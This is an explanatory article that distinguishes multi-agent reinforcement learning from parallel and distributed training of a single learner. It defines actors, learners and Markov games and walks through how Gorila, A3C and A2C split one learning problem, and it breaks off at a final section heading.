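# Multi-agent reinforcement learning compared with parallel and distributed reinforcement learning for a single learner

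## What do "agent", "worker", "actor" and "learner" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Many reinforcement learning systems run dozens or thousands of "agents" at once, a description that covers two different arrangements. In collective multi-agent learning, several agents act in one environment, like players on a football pitch, and each agent's actions change what the others experience. In parallel reinforcement learning, many processes work through separate copies of one task, and everything they collect is used to train a single policy, the rule by which a program chooses its actions. For example, a hundred machines might each run a copy of the Atari game Breakout, with actions in one game having no effect on the state of another.

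Researchers describe both arrangements with nearly the same words, and some of the words have changed sides over thirty years.

### The basic loop

The standard model of a task with one decision-maker is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and that one agent's action. Plaat (2020) says in *Learning to Play* that books on reinforcement learning mostly take this single-agent perspective.

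The agent tries to get a high return, which is the discounted sum of its future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy, and the action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents π, Q or both, and learning means changing the network's parameters θ.

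There are two common ways to change the parameters. Q-learning shifts Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted best value the network currently predicts from the next state. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. They compute a gradient, a list of small changes with one entry per parameter, and move θ in the direction ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · (G − V(s)), where G is the return that followed the action and V(s) is the estimated average return from that state. This makes the action more likely if G is above V(s) and less likely if G is below it. Methods that learn both π and V are called "actor-critic" methods, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.

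*Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which generates the experience, from the target policy, which the algorithm is trying to improve. The two are the same in on-policy learning but differ in off-policy learning, so an off-policy algorithm can reuse old experience, though learning is somewhat less stable.

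Experience replay requires off-policy learning because it reuses experience from older versions of the policy. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, stores each step (s, a, r, s′) in a memory and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive frames look almost alike, so training on them in order would make the updates strongly correlated. Random sampling reduces this correlation.

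*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports that DQN took 12 to 14 days to train on a graphics processor (GPU) for a single Atari game. Much of the vocabulary below comes from attempts to make training faster.

### Actors, learners and workers

The loop has two jobs, playing and updating, which different machines can do. An actor is a process that runs a policy in an environment and records the resulting experience. A learner is the process, or group of processes, that updates one set of policy parameters. "Worker" is the loosest term and covers any parallel process that serves a training run, whether it acts, computes gradients or does both. Liu and colleagues use "actor" and "learner" in these senses, and add the parameter server, which holds the current parameters and distributes copies. Software libraries follow the same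 division. According to *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* (2026), the library Acme runs actors, replay memory and learner as separate services, while RLlib lets users set the number of "rollout workers" and the number of learners independently.

In the strict sense, an agent is a decision-maker in the model of the task, whose actions help determine the next state or an agent's reward. The number of agents therefore depends on the task, not on how many actors and learners the computer system uses for training.

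Counts of agents, actors and learners can differ widely within one system. Nair and colleagues trained their system, Gorila, with 100 actors, 100 learners and 31 machines for the parameters. Each actor played its own copy of an Atari game, but the system produced one policy for one player, so by the strict definition it had one agent. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a training run with 120 agents, each with its own learner process, and 2,000 parallel arenas. For every episode, the system drew five agents at random from the population and put them in an arena together. With all arenas busy, there were 10,000 places to fill, or about 83 simultaneous copies of each agent on average. The number of agents in this run could reasonably be given as 5, 120 or 10,000, but a reader who wants to know whether agents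 interacted needs the number in each environment, which is five.

Each of these words also has a second, confusing use. "Actor" can mean the policy half of an actor-critic method, a mathematical function unrelated to the number of processes running. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) uses the word that way, but also uses "actor-learners" for program threads that both interact with the environment and compute gradients. In the paper's best-known algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), each actor-learner therefore contains an actor in the policy sense.

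"Learner" is used even less consistently. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses it to mean an agent in multi-agent learning and a worker in parallel learning. In *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (Liu and David, 2026), the learner is a component inside the agent, alongside the experience buffer and the network itself. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Samsami and Alimadad, 2020) uses "worker" for Gorila's actors and "worker agents" for A3C's threads. A figure such as "100 workers" gives the amount of parallelism but doesn't show whether any of them interacted with each other.

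### Two senses of "distributed"

Even before deep learning, "distributed" could refer to spreading out either the computation or the decisions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) sketches the history of distributed artificial intelligence, a field that grew up as researchers moved AI programs onto parallel hardware. Some researchers simply parallelised existing programs. Others built systems of separate modules that worked simultaneously on their own tasks towards a common goal, and this work led to the study of multi-agent systems.

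Reinforcement learning researchers first adopted the second meaning. One mid-1990s usage limited "distributed learning" to learning that requires several agents, and called a single agent learning on its own "centralized". *Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999) was aimed at problems such as power grids and traffic, where each node senses, acts and receives reward locally. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) used both "distributed" and "multi-agent" in the title *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Chen and colleagues credit that algorithm with the first convergence guarantee in the area, though only for problems small enough to write out as a table.

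The other meaning was originally called "parallel". *Parallel Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Grounds and Kudenko, 2007) describes a way to solve single-agent problems faster on parallel hardware. Each process runs a separate simulation, and the processes periodically exchange information about their weights. "Parallel" describes this method well, but the paper also calls the processes "agents", even though the problems are single-agent, and later papers kept that usage.

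Nair and colleagues introduced Gorila in 2015 and called it the first massively distributed architecture for deep reinforcement learning. They distinguished it from earlier distributed multi-agent systems, citing Weiss (1995) and Lauer and Riedmiller. In those systems, they explained, many agents act in one shared environment, and computation is distributed in the sense that control is decentralized. They also distinguished Gorila from concurrent reinforcement learning, where one agent deals with many parts of the world at once, such as the users of a website. Nair and colleagues wanted "to solve a single-agent problem more efficiently". Gorila would have counted as centralized learning in the usage of the mid-1990s, however many machines it ran on.

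That statement is about as clear as any in the literature. But the same paper also describes deploying "multiple agents running in parallel", and calls them actors only in the next sentence. A diagram caption then uses "the Gorila agent", singular, for the whole system.

Mnih and colleagues did the same a year later, writing of A3C that "we asynchronously execute multiple agents in parallel, on multiple instances of the environment". They also called A3C the most general and successful reinforcement learning agent to date, so the same experiment has sixteen agents in some paragraphs and one in others. "Actor-learner", the term they use in most of the technical description, is better, because no thread's actions affect another thread's game and all the gradients go into one shared set of parameters. There are still some reasons to call the threads agents. Each thread briefly keeps its own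 copy of the parameters and can follow its own exploration rule, meaning its own rate of trying random actions, and Mnih and colleagues found that this variety made training more robust. Viewed alone, a thread also looks just like an agent in an MDP.

### What the surveys count as distributed

Later surveys differ in what they include under distributed reinforcement learning. Samsami and Alimadad use "distributed deep reinforcement learning" to mean solving a single-agent problem with parallel computation. They describe multi-agent methods in one sentence, as several agents in a single shared environment, and leave them out. Liu and colleagues similarly treat the subject as a way to speed up training.

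Yin, Yu and colleagues (2022), in a survey also called *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that Samsami and Alimadad leave out the harder cases. Their own scheme starts with actors, learners and a coordinator that controls communication between them, then adds "agents cooperation" and "players evolution". A player here is a side in a game and may command several agents. For example, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of units fights opponents built into the game, has one player and many agents. Players evolve by self-play, in which they share a policy and train against its past versions, or by population play, in which each player has its own policy.

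The survey by Yin and colleagues covers Gorila, A3C and their successors at length, so Liu and colleagues describe it too narrowly when they say it is about the special field of multi-player, multi-agent learning.

This exchange is about how broadly to use the word "distributed", and nobody in it disputes how any system works. The narrow scope gives the word a definite meaning, but it would exclude programs like AlphaStar, which beat professional players at StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training relied on a population of players competing with one another and, according to Yin and colleagues, took 44 days on 1,800 ordinary processors and a large set of Google's specialised chips. A survey of distributed training that omitted it would be odd. With the wide scope, readers can't tell from the label whether the agents affected each other.

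Chen and colleagues chose a wide scope for a practical reason. Their algorithm reduces the number of messages between a central controller and the processes it coordinates, and those messages can be a bottleneck for a team of robots and for a cluster training one policy alike. They write one objective for both settings, the total loss summed over all "learners", and then say where the settings part: agents in a team are coupled through the effects of their joint action, while parallel workers are tied together only by the policy they have in common. (They also abbreviate distributed reinforcement learning as DRL, which in most other papers stands for deep reinforcement learning.)

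Usage of "distributed" still varies. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) uses the word for a networked multi-agent learning method. *Adaptive Policy Synchronization for Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces distributed deep reinforcement learning back to Gorila and A3C and includes no multi-agent work in that history.

Liu and David examined 18 reinforcement learning frameworks and environments, and they complain that people in the field use architectural terms "interchangeably and incorrectly". They treat coordinating several agents and spreading a computation over several machines as separate components. Seven of the 18 systems had a component for coordinating agents, four had one for distributed execution, and only RLlib and MARLlib had both. PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent environments, had no component for distributed execution.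 Acme had a component for distributed execution but none for coordinating agents. A system can therefore be multi-agent, distributed, both or neither.

### "Collective" and "distributional"

Wolpert and Tumer gave "collective" a technical meaning in the 1990s. They used "collective intelligence" for a large system of interacting processes that has little or no central control and a "world utility" function that scores the whole system's behaviour. They were most interested in systems where each process runs its own reinforcement learning algorithm. In a data network, for example, every router might learn where to send packets while the world utility measures total throughput. The hard part is choosing a private reward for each router so that routers pursuing their own rewards do not congest the network.

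In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert (2004) shortened the name and loosened the definition, requiring only agents that each pursue a private utility and a world utility for the whole system. They wrote that many collectives lack central control, but the formal definition does not require this. They also distinguished their subject from ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the latter, they said, designers usually give every agent the full world reward, which works for a few agents but not for hundreds or thousands. Collective multi-agent learning, in the sense of several learners whose actions are coupled, is broader than their definition because it requires no world utility and includes opponents as well as teammates.

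Roboticists have used "collective" in nearly the opposite sense. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) had four robots learn to open doors. Each robot practised on its own instance of the task, and the data from all four trained one policy on a central parameter server. Pooling the data gave better generalisation and shorter training times than using a single robot. This is parallel reinforcement learning with physical arms in place of simulators, since no robot could affect another robot's door. Yahya and colleagues took the term from cloud robotics, where it refers to the pooling of experience. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) uses "collective" differently, to describe a network of language models that train separately and swap samples of their output.

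"Distributional" reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary value function predicts only the average. It can therefore distinguish a guaranteed return of 10 from an even chance of 0 or 20. Despite the similar name, it is a separate idea from distributed reinforcement learning, and it can run on one processor or a thousand. An algorithm called D4PG combines the two, and its first two Ds stand for "distributed" and "distributional".

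## What separates a shared environment from parallel copies of one?

The distinction has to be based on the model of the task, because labels such as "agent" and "distributed" don't show whether anything in a system interacted. An MDP models a single decision-maker. The standard model for several is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game.

### The Markov game

Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a Markov game by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. At each step, every agent m picks an action aₘ, and these form the joint action a = (a₁, a₂, …). The environment then moves from state s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and agent m receives the reward Rₘ(s, a, s′). The notation is the same as for an MDP, except that a is the joint action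 and each agent has its own reward function.

The definition reduces to an MDP when there is only one agent. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that it reduces to a matrix game when there is only one state. In a matrix game, the players choose at the same moment and a table gives the payoffs.

An agent's expected return in a Markov game depends on every agent's policy, so its best policy is defined only once the others' policies are known. Zhang and colleagues give the Nash equilibrium as the most common substitute for a single best policy. It is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent could raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy.

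*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) argues that an MDP treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman built a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid and trained a Q-learner for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. The finished policy won 99.4% of its completed games against the random opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written one, and none against a new Q-learner trained specifically to beat it. Its score depended on the opponent, whereas a fixed policy in an MDP has one expected return from a given starting state.

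### Two objectives side by side

Chen and colleagues, whose single objective for both settings came up earlier, also write out the two special cases. They use losses, which are negative rewards, so lower is better. For a cooperating team the problem is:

minimise over (π₁, π₂, …): Σₘ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ℓₘ( s(t), (a₁(t), a₂(t), …) ) ]

For parallel workers it is:

minimise over π: Σₘ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ℓₘ( sₘ(t), aₘ(t) ) ]

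In the multi-agent problem, the agents share one state, s(t), which changes with their joint action, and each agent's loss ℓₘ depends on the whole joint action. In the parallel problem, each worker has its own state, indexed by m, and its loss depends only on its own state and action. The workers share a single policy π, while the team has a list of policies. Chen and colleagues let the workers' losses and starting states vary, provided they come from the same distributions, so every worker faces the same MDP on average.

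The team formula covers only cooperation, because it adds up the agents' losses. In a zero-sum game, two opponents' losses always total zero, so there would be nothing to minimise. The general Markov game avoids this by giving each agent its own objective.

The change between the formulas gives the workers separate states and a common policy, but these don't have to go together. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) defines a "parallel MDP" as a number of identical, independent copies of one MDP and allows a different policy in each copy. So the separate states and losses, not the common policy, must be what keeps the workers from interfering with each other.

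### Why parallel copies split into separate problems

Take M copies of an MDP and treat the whole collection as one system. Its state is s = (s₁, s₂, …), with one entry per copy, and its joint action is a = (a₁, a₂, …). Each copy moves on its own, so:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ₘ P(s′ₘ | sₘ, aₘ) and Rₘ(s, a) = R(sₘ, aₘ)

This satisfies the definition of a Markov game, so parallel reinforcement learning is formally a special case of the multi-agent model, though a degenerate one. The probability that worker 1 lands in s′₁ is the joint probability summed over every possible next state of the other copies. The factor P(s′₁ | s₁, a₁) appears in every term, so it comes out of the sum. The remaining factors add up to 1, because each of the other copies has to land somewhere. That leaves P(s′₁ | s₁, a₁), which doesn't include a₂, a₃ or any other worker's action. Worker 1's reward doesn't include them either.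 The same argument applies at every later step, so worker 1's expected return depends only on its own policy and starting state.

Worker 1's best policy is therefore the optimal policy of the single MDP, even if all the other workers act at random. Watching the other copies wouldn't help worker 1, since their states carry no information about its own future. Because the copies are identical, a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in all, so it makes sense to train just one policy. With one policy and identical losses, Chen and colleagues' sum over M workers is M times the loss of a single worker, so minimising either minimises the other.

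A3C's threads share parameters, so a gradient from one thread changes which actions the others choose next. This doesn't couple their environments, because coupling is a property of the transition function P and the reward function R, which determine what those actions do and don't depend on the shared parameters.

The argument holds only if both the transitions and the rewards factorise. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies a case where only the transitions do. Several rovers explore Mars, and each one's actions affect only its own location and the data it has collected. But if two rovers run the same experiment at similar sites, ground control learns little from the second result. Two pictures of the same area, however, may be worth more together than apart because they allow a 3D model. Whether a rover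 should visit a site therefore depends on what the other rovers do, even if they are on opposite sides of the planet.

Becker and colleagues also set out when such a problem does come apart. If the state, transitions, observations and rewards all separate, and each agent can see its own part of the state, the result is a set of independent MDPs, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time method. If even one kind of independence is missing, they write, a non-trivial multi-agent problem remains. Current work still uses the rover structure: in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), each agent's state changes independently, but a single global reward depends on everyone's states and actions. ("Submodular" means, roughly, that each extra contribution adds less when there are already many.)

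One agent's actions can also directly affect another agent's transitions. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives an example in which two rovers on different sides of an obstacle both try to move it, so where each one ends up depends on what the other did. In another of its examples, one rover switches on a flashlight and changes what a second rover can see. This also affects the second rover's transitions if its state includes the light around it.

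A shared environment here means one in which an agent's actions can affect another agent's transitions or rewards. Being exposed to the same conditions isn't enough. Becker and colleagues allow for external features, such as weather or the time of day, that affect the agents but that no agent can affect. Two rovers in the same dust storm share an environment in the everyday sense, but the storm alone doesn't make one rover's actions affect the other.

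Whether agents affect one another can depend on how finely the task is modelled. Becker and colleagues treat drones flying through the same airspace as independent because each square of their map covers a mile, and at that scale the drones don't interfere with each other. On a map with ten-metre squares, they might collide. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) defines a relaxed form of transition independence, with a parameter δ, for such cases. A claim that agents are independent is therefore sometimes an approximation, used when the coupling is weak enough to ignore for the purpose at hand.

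### A two-action example

The smallest example has one state and two learners, each choosing between actions A and B. Learner 1 chooses A with probability p, and learner 2 with probability q. Each adjusts its own probability by following the gradient of its expected reward.

Suppose first that the learners work in separate copies, where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. Learner 1's expected reward is p, so the gradient with respect to p is always 1. Learner 1 should therefore move towards A, whatever the value of q.

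Now the two learners play one game, which gives each of them a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If learner 1 chooses A with probability p and learner 2 chooses A with probability q, learner 1's expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and its gradient in p is 2q − 1. If learner 2 chooses A 80% of the time, the gradient is 0.6 and learner 1 should move towards A. If learner 2 chooses A 30% of the time, the gradient is −0.4 and learner 1 should move towards B. At q = ½, the gradient is 0, so changing p doesn't affect learner 1's expected reward.

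The direction can change in the middle of training. Start with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and let each learner add a tenth of its gradient at every update:

| Update | p | q | Learner 1's gradient (2q − 1) | Learner 2's gradient (2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | −0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.320 | −0.360 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.332 | −0.336 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.337 | −0.326 | −0.019 |

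Learner 2 moves towards A for three updates, then turns back towards B because learner 1's choice probability has crossed one half. If they continue, both end up always choosing B. The payoff table stayed the same throughout, and the only change in learner 2's environment was learner 1's behaviour. With more states and agents, such changes produce learning dynamics peculiar to games, such as cycling.

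*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) gives a formula that covers both halves of the example. Write r_AB for learner 1's payoff when it plays A and the other player plays B, and so on for the other combinations. The gradient in p is uq − (r_BB − r_AB), where u = (r_AA + r_BB) − (r_BA + r_AB). Here u measures how much A's advantage over B depends on what the other player does. It is 2 in the matching game and 0 in the separate copies, where the gradient therefore does not depend on q.

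The learners can be coupled even when u = 0. Suppose that A gives learner 1 one point and B gives it none, as before, but learner 1 also gets five points whenever learner 2 chooses A. Learner 1's reward now depends mostly on learner 2, but its gradient is still 1 because its own action doesn't affect whether it gets the five points. In uncoupled copies, each learner's best policy is always independent of the others, and the same is true in some coupled games.

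The example also shows why parallel copies help. A real learner doesn't know its gradient and has to estimate it from plays. In the separate copies, a simple policy-gradient estimate from one play is 1/p if the learner chose A and 0 if it chose B. Its mean is 1, the true gradient, and its variance is 1/p − 1, which is 1 at p = ½. If M workers with the same p each make an independent estimate, the average has the same mean and a variance M times smaller. At p = ½, a hundred workers reduce the variance to 0.01 and the typical error from 1 to 0.1. The estimates must be independent, because a hundred simulators started from the same random seed would repeat one play a hundred times, and their average would be no better than one estimate.

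The same averaging goes wrong across the two players of the matching game because their gradients are different quantities, not two noisy measurements of one. At the start of the table, the true gradients are −0.4 and 0.2, and their average of −0.1 is wrong for both players. A valid approach is to run a hundred copies of the whole game and average each learner's estimates separately across the copies. For learner 1, this gives a precise estimate of 2q − 1 at the current q, though the next update will change q. Large multi-agent training runs often combine the two arrangements in this way, with coupling inside each copy and none between copies.

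### Four questions to ask of any system

Much of the confusion comes from treating several separate facts about a system as one. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Are the actions coupled?
2. How many objectives are there?
3. How many sets of parameters does the system learn?
4. How many processes run?

Whether the problem is a game depends only on the answer about coupling. The other three questions can have either answer in both games and uncoupled problems.

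The number of processes does not distinguish a shared environment from parallel copies of one. In another run of Littman's soccer experiment, two Q-learners trained against each other, each with its own table of values, and a game like that can run in one process. Gorila ran on many machines but had only one decision-maker.

The number of parameter sets doesn't distinguish a shared environment from parallel copies either. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) trained agents in the same coupled environments in several ways, including with a separate network for each agent and with one network for all. This choice affects how well the agents learn, but not the rules of the environment. Pooling data isn't unique to the parallel setting, since each agent in their proposed method also learns from the other agents' experience.

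Zhang and colleagues class Markov games as fully cooperative, fully competitive or mixed. In fully cooperative games, all agents usually have the same reward function. The matching game is fully cooperative and has a single objective, yet each learner's gradient still depends on the other learner. Conversely, one worker could earn points for A in its own copy of the environment while another earned points for B in a second copy. The workers would have different objectives and policies, but they would not be playing a game, because each could solve its problem without knowing that the other exists.

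| System | Coupled? | Objectives | Parameter sets | Processes or copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorila on one Atari game | No | 1 | 1 | 100 actors, 100 learners |
| StarCraft team with one network, from Christianos and colleagues | Yes | 1 | 1 | 4 copies of the game |
| Two soccer Q-learners, from Littman | Yes | 2, opposed | 2 | 1 is enough |

Gorila and the StarCraft team have the same entries for objectives and parameter sets, and both use several copies of the game. They still differ in kind because the StarCraft marines fight in the same game, so when one dies, the others face a harder fight. Events in one of Gorila's Atari games don't change the situation in another.

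One could reasonably object that cooperative agents with a single objective don't need to be separate decision-makers, because a central controller could choose the whole joint action in an ordinary MDP. Chen and colleagues say that the team problem can be viewed this way. But the set of joint actions becomes very large, with 9,765,625 for ten agents that have five actions each. Becker and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty, that this treatment assumes every agent has the same complete view of the world. Rovers that can't communicate lack that view, so each has to act on what it sees itself. Answering the coupling question therefore requires specifying the decision-makers, which depends on what information each agent has when it acts.

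K-Myriad is harder to classify. De Paola and colleagues train up to 50 policies in independent copies of a simulator, before there is any reward, to visit as wide a range of states as possible. They distinguish this from multi-agent learning because separate copies prevent the agents from interfering with each other. The copies do keep the transitions independent, but the policies share one objective, the entropy of their pooled visits, which is high when the visits are spread evenly. Suppose an environment has two rooms, and two policies spend fractions p and q of their time in the left one. The pooled visits are most even when p + q = 1, so the best p is 1 − q, which depends on the other policy, as in the matching game. During this stage K-Myriad has independent transitions and a coupled goal, like the Mars rovers. The coupling ends when a real task arrives, because De Paola and colleagues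 then pick the most promising policy and use it as the starting point for ordinary single-agent training.

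## How do Gorila, A3C and A2C split one learning problem?

A reinforcement learning algorithm follows a gradient that is an average over experience, so several workers can each compute part of it. Gorila, A3C and A2C all split the problem this way. They differ mainly in how the gradients reach the shared parameters and in whether fast workers wait for slow ones.

### Gorila: gradients sent to a parameter server

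Nair and colleagues grouped Gorila's actors and learner processes into 100 "bundles", each with one actor, one learner process and a replay memory. They split the network across the parameter server's 31 machines, so that each machine stored and updated its own slice. Every bundle repeats the same cycle:

1. The bundle copies the current parameters from the server.
2. The actor takes one step in its own Atari game and stores that step in the bundle's memory. It usually picks the action with the highest Q value and occasionally a random one.
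3. The learner process draws a random batch from the memory and computes the gradient of the DQN loss, (r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))².
4. The learner process sends the gradient to the server, which changes the parameters without waiting for the other bundles.

The symbol θ⁻ stands for the parameters of the "target network", an older copy that each learner process refreshes after every 60,000 updates on the server. Keeping this copy fixed between refreshes makes Q-learning with a neural network more stable.

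Only gradients and parameters travel between machines in this setup. (Gorila's design also allows one common replay memory, and sharing experience instead of gradients is the basis of Ape-X and IMPALA.)

While one bundle computes its gradient, the other 99 are changing the parameters, so every gradient is slightly out of date when it arrives. The server therefore discards gradients older than a set limit. Each bundle also discards any gradient whose loss is several standard deviations above its recent average. Nair and colleagues needed these safeguards because their cluster also ran other jobs, and machines could slow down or disappear during training.

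Nair and colleagues compared Gorila with single-GPU DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. Gorila trained for up to 6 days and DQN for 12 to 14. Gorila scored higher on 41 games when play began from positions in a human professional's games, and on 31 when play began at the normal start after a random number of idle frames. They suggest that 100 actors see many more states than one, so the policy copes better with unfamiliar positions. On Enduro and Freeway, however, Gorila got less than 40% of DQN's normalised score in both tests.

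Gorila passed DQN's best score within 12 hours on 23 games and within 36 hours on 38 games. Nair and colleagues call this roughly ten times faster for most games, while Mnih and colleagues say Gorila was over 20 times faster on many. Both descriptions fit the figures, since 36 hours is about a ninth of DQN's training time and 12 hours is about a twenty-sixth. Gorila saved elapsed time but used far more computation, because it ran on over a hundred machines for days, while DQN ran on one GPU for two weeks.

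### A3C: threads that write without waiting

Mnih and colleagues moved the arrangement onto one machine with 16 processor cores and no GPU. Sixteen threads share the parameters in the machine's memory, so they don't have to send gradients over a network. Each thread copies the shared parameters θ into a private set θ′, plays its own copy of the game for up to five actions, computes a gradient, uses it to update the shared parameters, and starts again.

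The gradient for the policy is ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ′) · A, where A is the estimated advantage of the action:

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

This advantage adds the k rewards the thread received to the network's estimate of the rewards after them, then subtracts the network's estimate for the starting state. With five actions, k is 5 for the first and 1 for the last. Suppose γ is 0.99, the only reward is one point on the fifth action, and the network values the first state at 2.5 and the final state at 2. The first action's advantage is 0.96 + 1.90 − 2.5 = 0.36, so the update makes that action more likely. A3C also adds a small bonus for the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which makes the policy less likely to settle on one action too early.

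Threads don't lock the parameters while writing, so two threads can overwrite parts of each other's changes. Each thread writes only once every five actions, which makes such overwrites less frequent.

A3C reduces the correlation between updates, as DQN's replay does, but without storing past experience. One thread may be starting a game of Breakout while another is about to lose its last ball, so gradients that arrive around the same time come from very different states. The data is also recent enough for on-policy methods such as actor-critic. For the Q-learning variants, Mnih and colleagues increased the variety further by giving threads different rates of random action, which eventually fell to 1%, 10% or 50%. The disadvantage of A3C is that it uses each piece of experience only once. Mnih and colleagues suggest that adding replay could greatly reduce the amount of play needed, especially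 where the simulator is slow.

They tested A3C on 57 Atari games. In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a professional human player.

| Method | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 4 days, 100 machines | 215.2% | 71.3% |
| Prioritized DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
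| A3C with a recurrent network | 4 days, 16 cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C had the best mean at the time, but Prioritized DQN, which replays surprising experience more often, had the better median. A few games with very high scores pull the mean up. On Atlantis, A3C scored 911,091 points, while the professional in Gorila's tests scored 26,575. With that professional's score and Gorila's figure for random play as baselines, Atlantis alone adds about 120 percentage points to A3C's mean of 496.8%. The hardware result is more impressive, because A3C trained for one day on 16 cores and nearly matched the median Gorila reached after four days on 100 machines.

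To measure scaling, Mnih and colleagues timed how long each method took to reach a reference score on seven games. A3C was 2.1 times faster with two threads than with one, 3.7 times with four, 6.9 times with eight and 12.5 times with sixteen. One-step Q-learning was 24.1 times faster with sixteen threads, which extra computing power alone can't explain. It also needed less experience to reach a given score with more threads. Mnih and colleagues conjecture that parallel threads reduce the bias of one-step methods.

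### Many learning processes, one learner

A3C has only one learner in the statistical sense, although each of its sixteen threads computes gradients and changes parameters. As with the separate copies in the two-action example, every thread's gradient is a noisy estimate of the same quantity, the change in the expected return J(θ) near the current θ. The shared parameters replace each thread's private copy after at most five actions.

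Sixteen separate training runs on the same machine, by contrast, would have sixteen sets of parameters and produce sixteen policies, and experience from one run would not improve another.

Assran, Romoff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gossip-based Actor-Learner Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that n synchronous A2C "agents" with b simulators each are mathematically equivalent to one agent with nb simulators if they average their gradients before every update. The equivalence is only approximate for A3C, because its threads compute gradients from slightly different versions of θ.

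### A2C: one batch, one update

A2C removes these differences between versions by making everyone wait. Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017), in *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published an early version under the name PAAC, for parallel advantage actor-critic. It keeps a single copy of the network. At every step, a master process feeds the current states of 32 games through the network together and samples an action for each. Eight workers carry out the actions in the games. After five steps, the master has 32 × 5 = 160 pieces of experience, and it makes one update with their average gradient:

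(1/160) Σ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · A

PAAC adds the same kind of entropy bonus as A3C. All 160 actions come from the current policy, so no gradient is stale. GPUs also process 32 game screens much more efficiently in one batch than one at a time.

PAAC's workers only run the games, and the master computes the gradient itself. Yin and colleagues instead describe a coordinator that waits for every actor's gradient. Both methods produce the same update, because averaging the mean gradients of equal-sized groups gives the mean gradient of the whole batch.

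The name A2C, which is A3C without "asynchronous", became familiar through Baselines, OpenAI's collection of reference implementations. OpenAI's version waits for each actor to finish its segment of experience and then averages over all the actors. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation still defines A2C as a synchronous, deterministic variant of A3C that uses multiple workers to avoid a replay buffer.

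A toy problem shows the effect of waiting for all workers before updating. Suppose one parameter, θ, has a best value of 1, the gradient at θ is 1 − θ, and each update adds 0.2 times the gradient. If ten workers take turns, each reading the latest value, θ rises from 0 to 0.89. If all ten read θ = 0 before any of them writes, each adds 0.2 and θ ends at 2, as far from the target as it began. If they average their gradients and make one update, θ moves only to 0.2. Averaging is safe here but slow. Multiplying the step size by ten would speed it up but cause the same jump to 2.

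Clemente and colleagues saw this trade-off in their experiments. They increased the step size in proportion to the number of game copies running in parallel. Most choices between 16 and 256 copies gave similar scores for the same amount of experience, and larger numbers reached those scores in less time. With 256 copies, however, training diverged on three of the four games they tested.

PAAC trained in 12 to 15 hours on one GPU, depending on the network. Clemente and colleagues report that it beat Gorila and A3C on 8 of 12 Atari games each. The comparison with A3C is weak because A3C was scored on games that started from positions reached by human players, while PAAC's games started normally.

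### Did the asynchrony itself help?

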